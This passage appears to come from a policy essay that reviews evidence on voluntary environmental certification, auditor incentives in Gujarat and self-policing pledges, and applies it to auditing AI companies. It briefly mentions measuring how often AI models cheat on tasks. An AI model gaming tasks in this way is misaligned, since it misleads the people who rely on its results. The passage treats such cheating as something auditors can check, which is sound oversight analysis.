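They dealt with self-selection in two steps. First, they used each site's past violations, emissions, number of inspections, size, neighbourhood and state laws to estimate how likely it was to seek certification. Sites with a middling record were more likely to do so than those that had always complied or never had. Second, they compared violations at certified and uncertified sites, adjusting for most of these factors and for the estimated influence of unmeasured ones, such as how seriously managers took the problem.

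Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time a site spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or by their account about 25 days a year. The unadjusted averages they report differ by only about four days a year, with certified sites out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Their table also gives 11.4% as the average for all sites, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustments, which imply that the certified sites would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification.

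To separate the effect of certification from the reasons for seeking it, the researchers wanted a factor that influenced certification but had no other link to compliance. They chose past emissions, arguing that air pollution rules mostly concern equipment and procedures rather than the amount emitted. That is debatable, because a heavy polluter may have more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to break. They report that the result doesn't depend on this choice, but without it the correction relies on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed.

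The timing is also imprecise. A site that got its certificate in late 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, including many months before the audit. This could hide part of the benefit, or credit certification with improvements the site made for other reasons.

Even if the estimate is right, it is an average, so many certificates could have changed nothing. If half of the 151 sites had not improved, the other half would have needed to improve by about 15 percentage points each to produce the same result. A buyer can't tell from a certificate whether a supplier improved.

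Still, this is better evidence than exists for any AI certificate. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average. They suggest that ISO 14001 worked where Responsible Care did not because outside auditors discouraged members from shirking. Regulators and plant managers often made this point in interviews, but the study didn't test it. Prakash and Potoski also don't claim that certification would work as well under weaker laws. The certified sites had to obey detailed air pollution rules anyway, and the management system helped them do so. An AI developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has far fewer such rules to follow.

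### Changing who pays the auditor

In most certification schemes, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as AI companies may do under the 2026 White House accord. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned plants to it at random, so self-selection could not explain the difference between plants under the two arrangements.

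Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost around 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

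The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None used to check auditors | A random 20% of readings |
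| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Random assignment prevented plants from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. The fixed fee from the pool covered the cost of real measurements and didn't depend on the result.

An auditor could still have taken the fee and invented the readings, so engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. If an auditor had invented ten readings and each had a separate 20% chance of being repeated, there would have been only about an 11% chance that none of them were repeated (0.8 to the power of 10).

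In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had engineers repeat the measurements at some of those plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

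Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, since the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained above the limits. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.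 In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for much of the reduction, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11, though the researchers had other evidence that the high readings were genuine. They couldn't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but its timing was not randomised.

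The Gujarat result is the strongest evidence in this field that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. It also suggests that honest auditing changes a company's conduct when someone acts on the reports. Under the White House accord, an auditor reports to the company's own board, not to a regulator that can cut off its electricity.

### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

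Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which US industrial sites followed through on commitments to find and correct their own violations of the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment.

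These two findings are compatible, because a regulator can inspect a company often without threatening it. A company that volunteers under a direct threat may only want to end the threat. The study can't fully separate this motive from self-selection, since the sites that volunteered without a threat may have been more conscientious to begin with. Either way, promises made under pressure deserve more suspicion, and AI companies have often signed theirs while governments were considering regulation.

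Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Together with the findings on Responsible Care, this suggests that the companies with the most to gain from appearing to regulate themselves may be the least likely to do so. The evidence on ISO 14001 looks somewhat more hopeful. When Potoski and Prakash limited their analysis to sites with perfect records, the estimated benefit fell from 7.7 to 6.5 percentage points, so certification may have helped weaker sites slightly more. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, but certification does add an outside audit, which a promise of self-policing lacks.

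Results for other voluntary programmes are mixed. Potoski and Prakash cite one study in which American electricity companies that promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions cut them no more than companies that hadn't promised. They cite another in which companies' releases of certain toxic chemicals fell significantly after the companies joined 33/50, a US government programme for reducing those chemicals.

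In a 2018 experiment, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when deciding what to do. The code had no observable effect on their decisions compared with those of a control group.

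This experiment's subject is the closest to AI of all the evidence, and random assignment rules out self-selection, but it tested only a small part of what a pledge might do. Participants made hypothetical choices after seeing a general text once. A company that signs a specific pledge may also hire staff, set deadlines and give employees a document to cite when they object to a decision. The result still gives a reason to doubt that publishing principles will do much on its own.

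### What outsiders can measure

King and Lenox acknowledged that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". They had ten years of data on the same chemicals, including three years from before the code, and members and non-members alike had to report. Researchers studying ISO 14001 could use regulators' records of violations, and in Gujarat an engineer could sample the same chimney again ten days later.

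Some AI safety claims can be checked by measurement, as emissions can. Anyone can measure how often a model on sale refuses dangerous requests or cheats on tasks. A second tester could repeat a sample of a developer's private tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, if the developer kept the exact version of the model and shared the questions. The Gujarat reform could be adapted for AI, with developers paying into a common fund and an independent body assigning the auditors.

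An outsider cannot directly check many important practices at AI companies afterward, such as whether staff tested a model before using it internally, who had access to its weights, or whether executives seriously considered a pause. An auditor has to rely on logs and interviews, which the company largely controls, so a public promise about such practices can serve as the "smoke screen" that King and Lenox described.

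Even with better data, there are too few frontier developers for this kind of statistics. King and Lenox's main estimate of 0.045 had a margin of error (one standard error) of 0.014, based on 8,908 yearly observations of companies. The 16 White House signatories, observed for six years, would provide only 96. If everything else were the same, the margin of error would grow to about:

0.014 × √(8,908 / 96) ≈ 0.135

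That is three times the size of the effect, so researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. Studies of AI pledges will probably have to follow individual companies closely, or compare many models or tests within each company.

However, self-regulation can be easier when an industry has few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the federal nuclear regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and the closest equivalent to that regulator,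 the EU's AI Office, has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.
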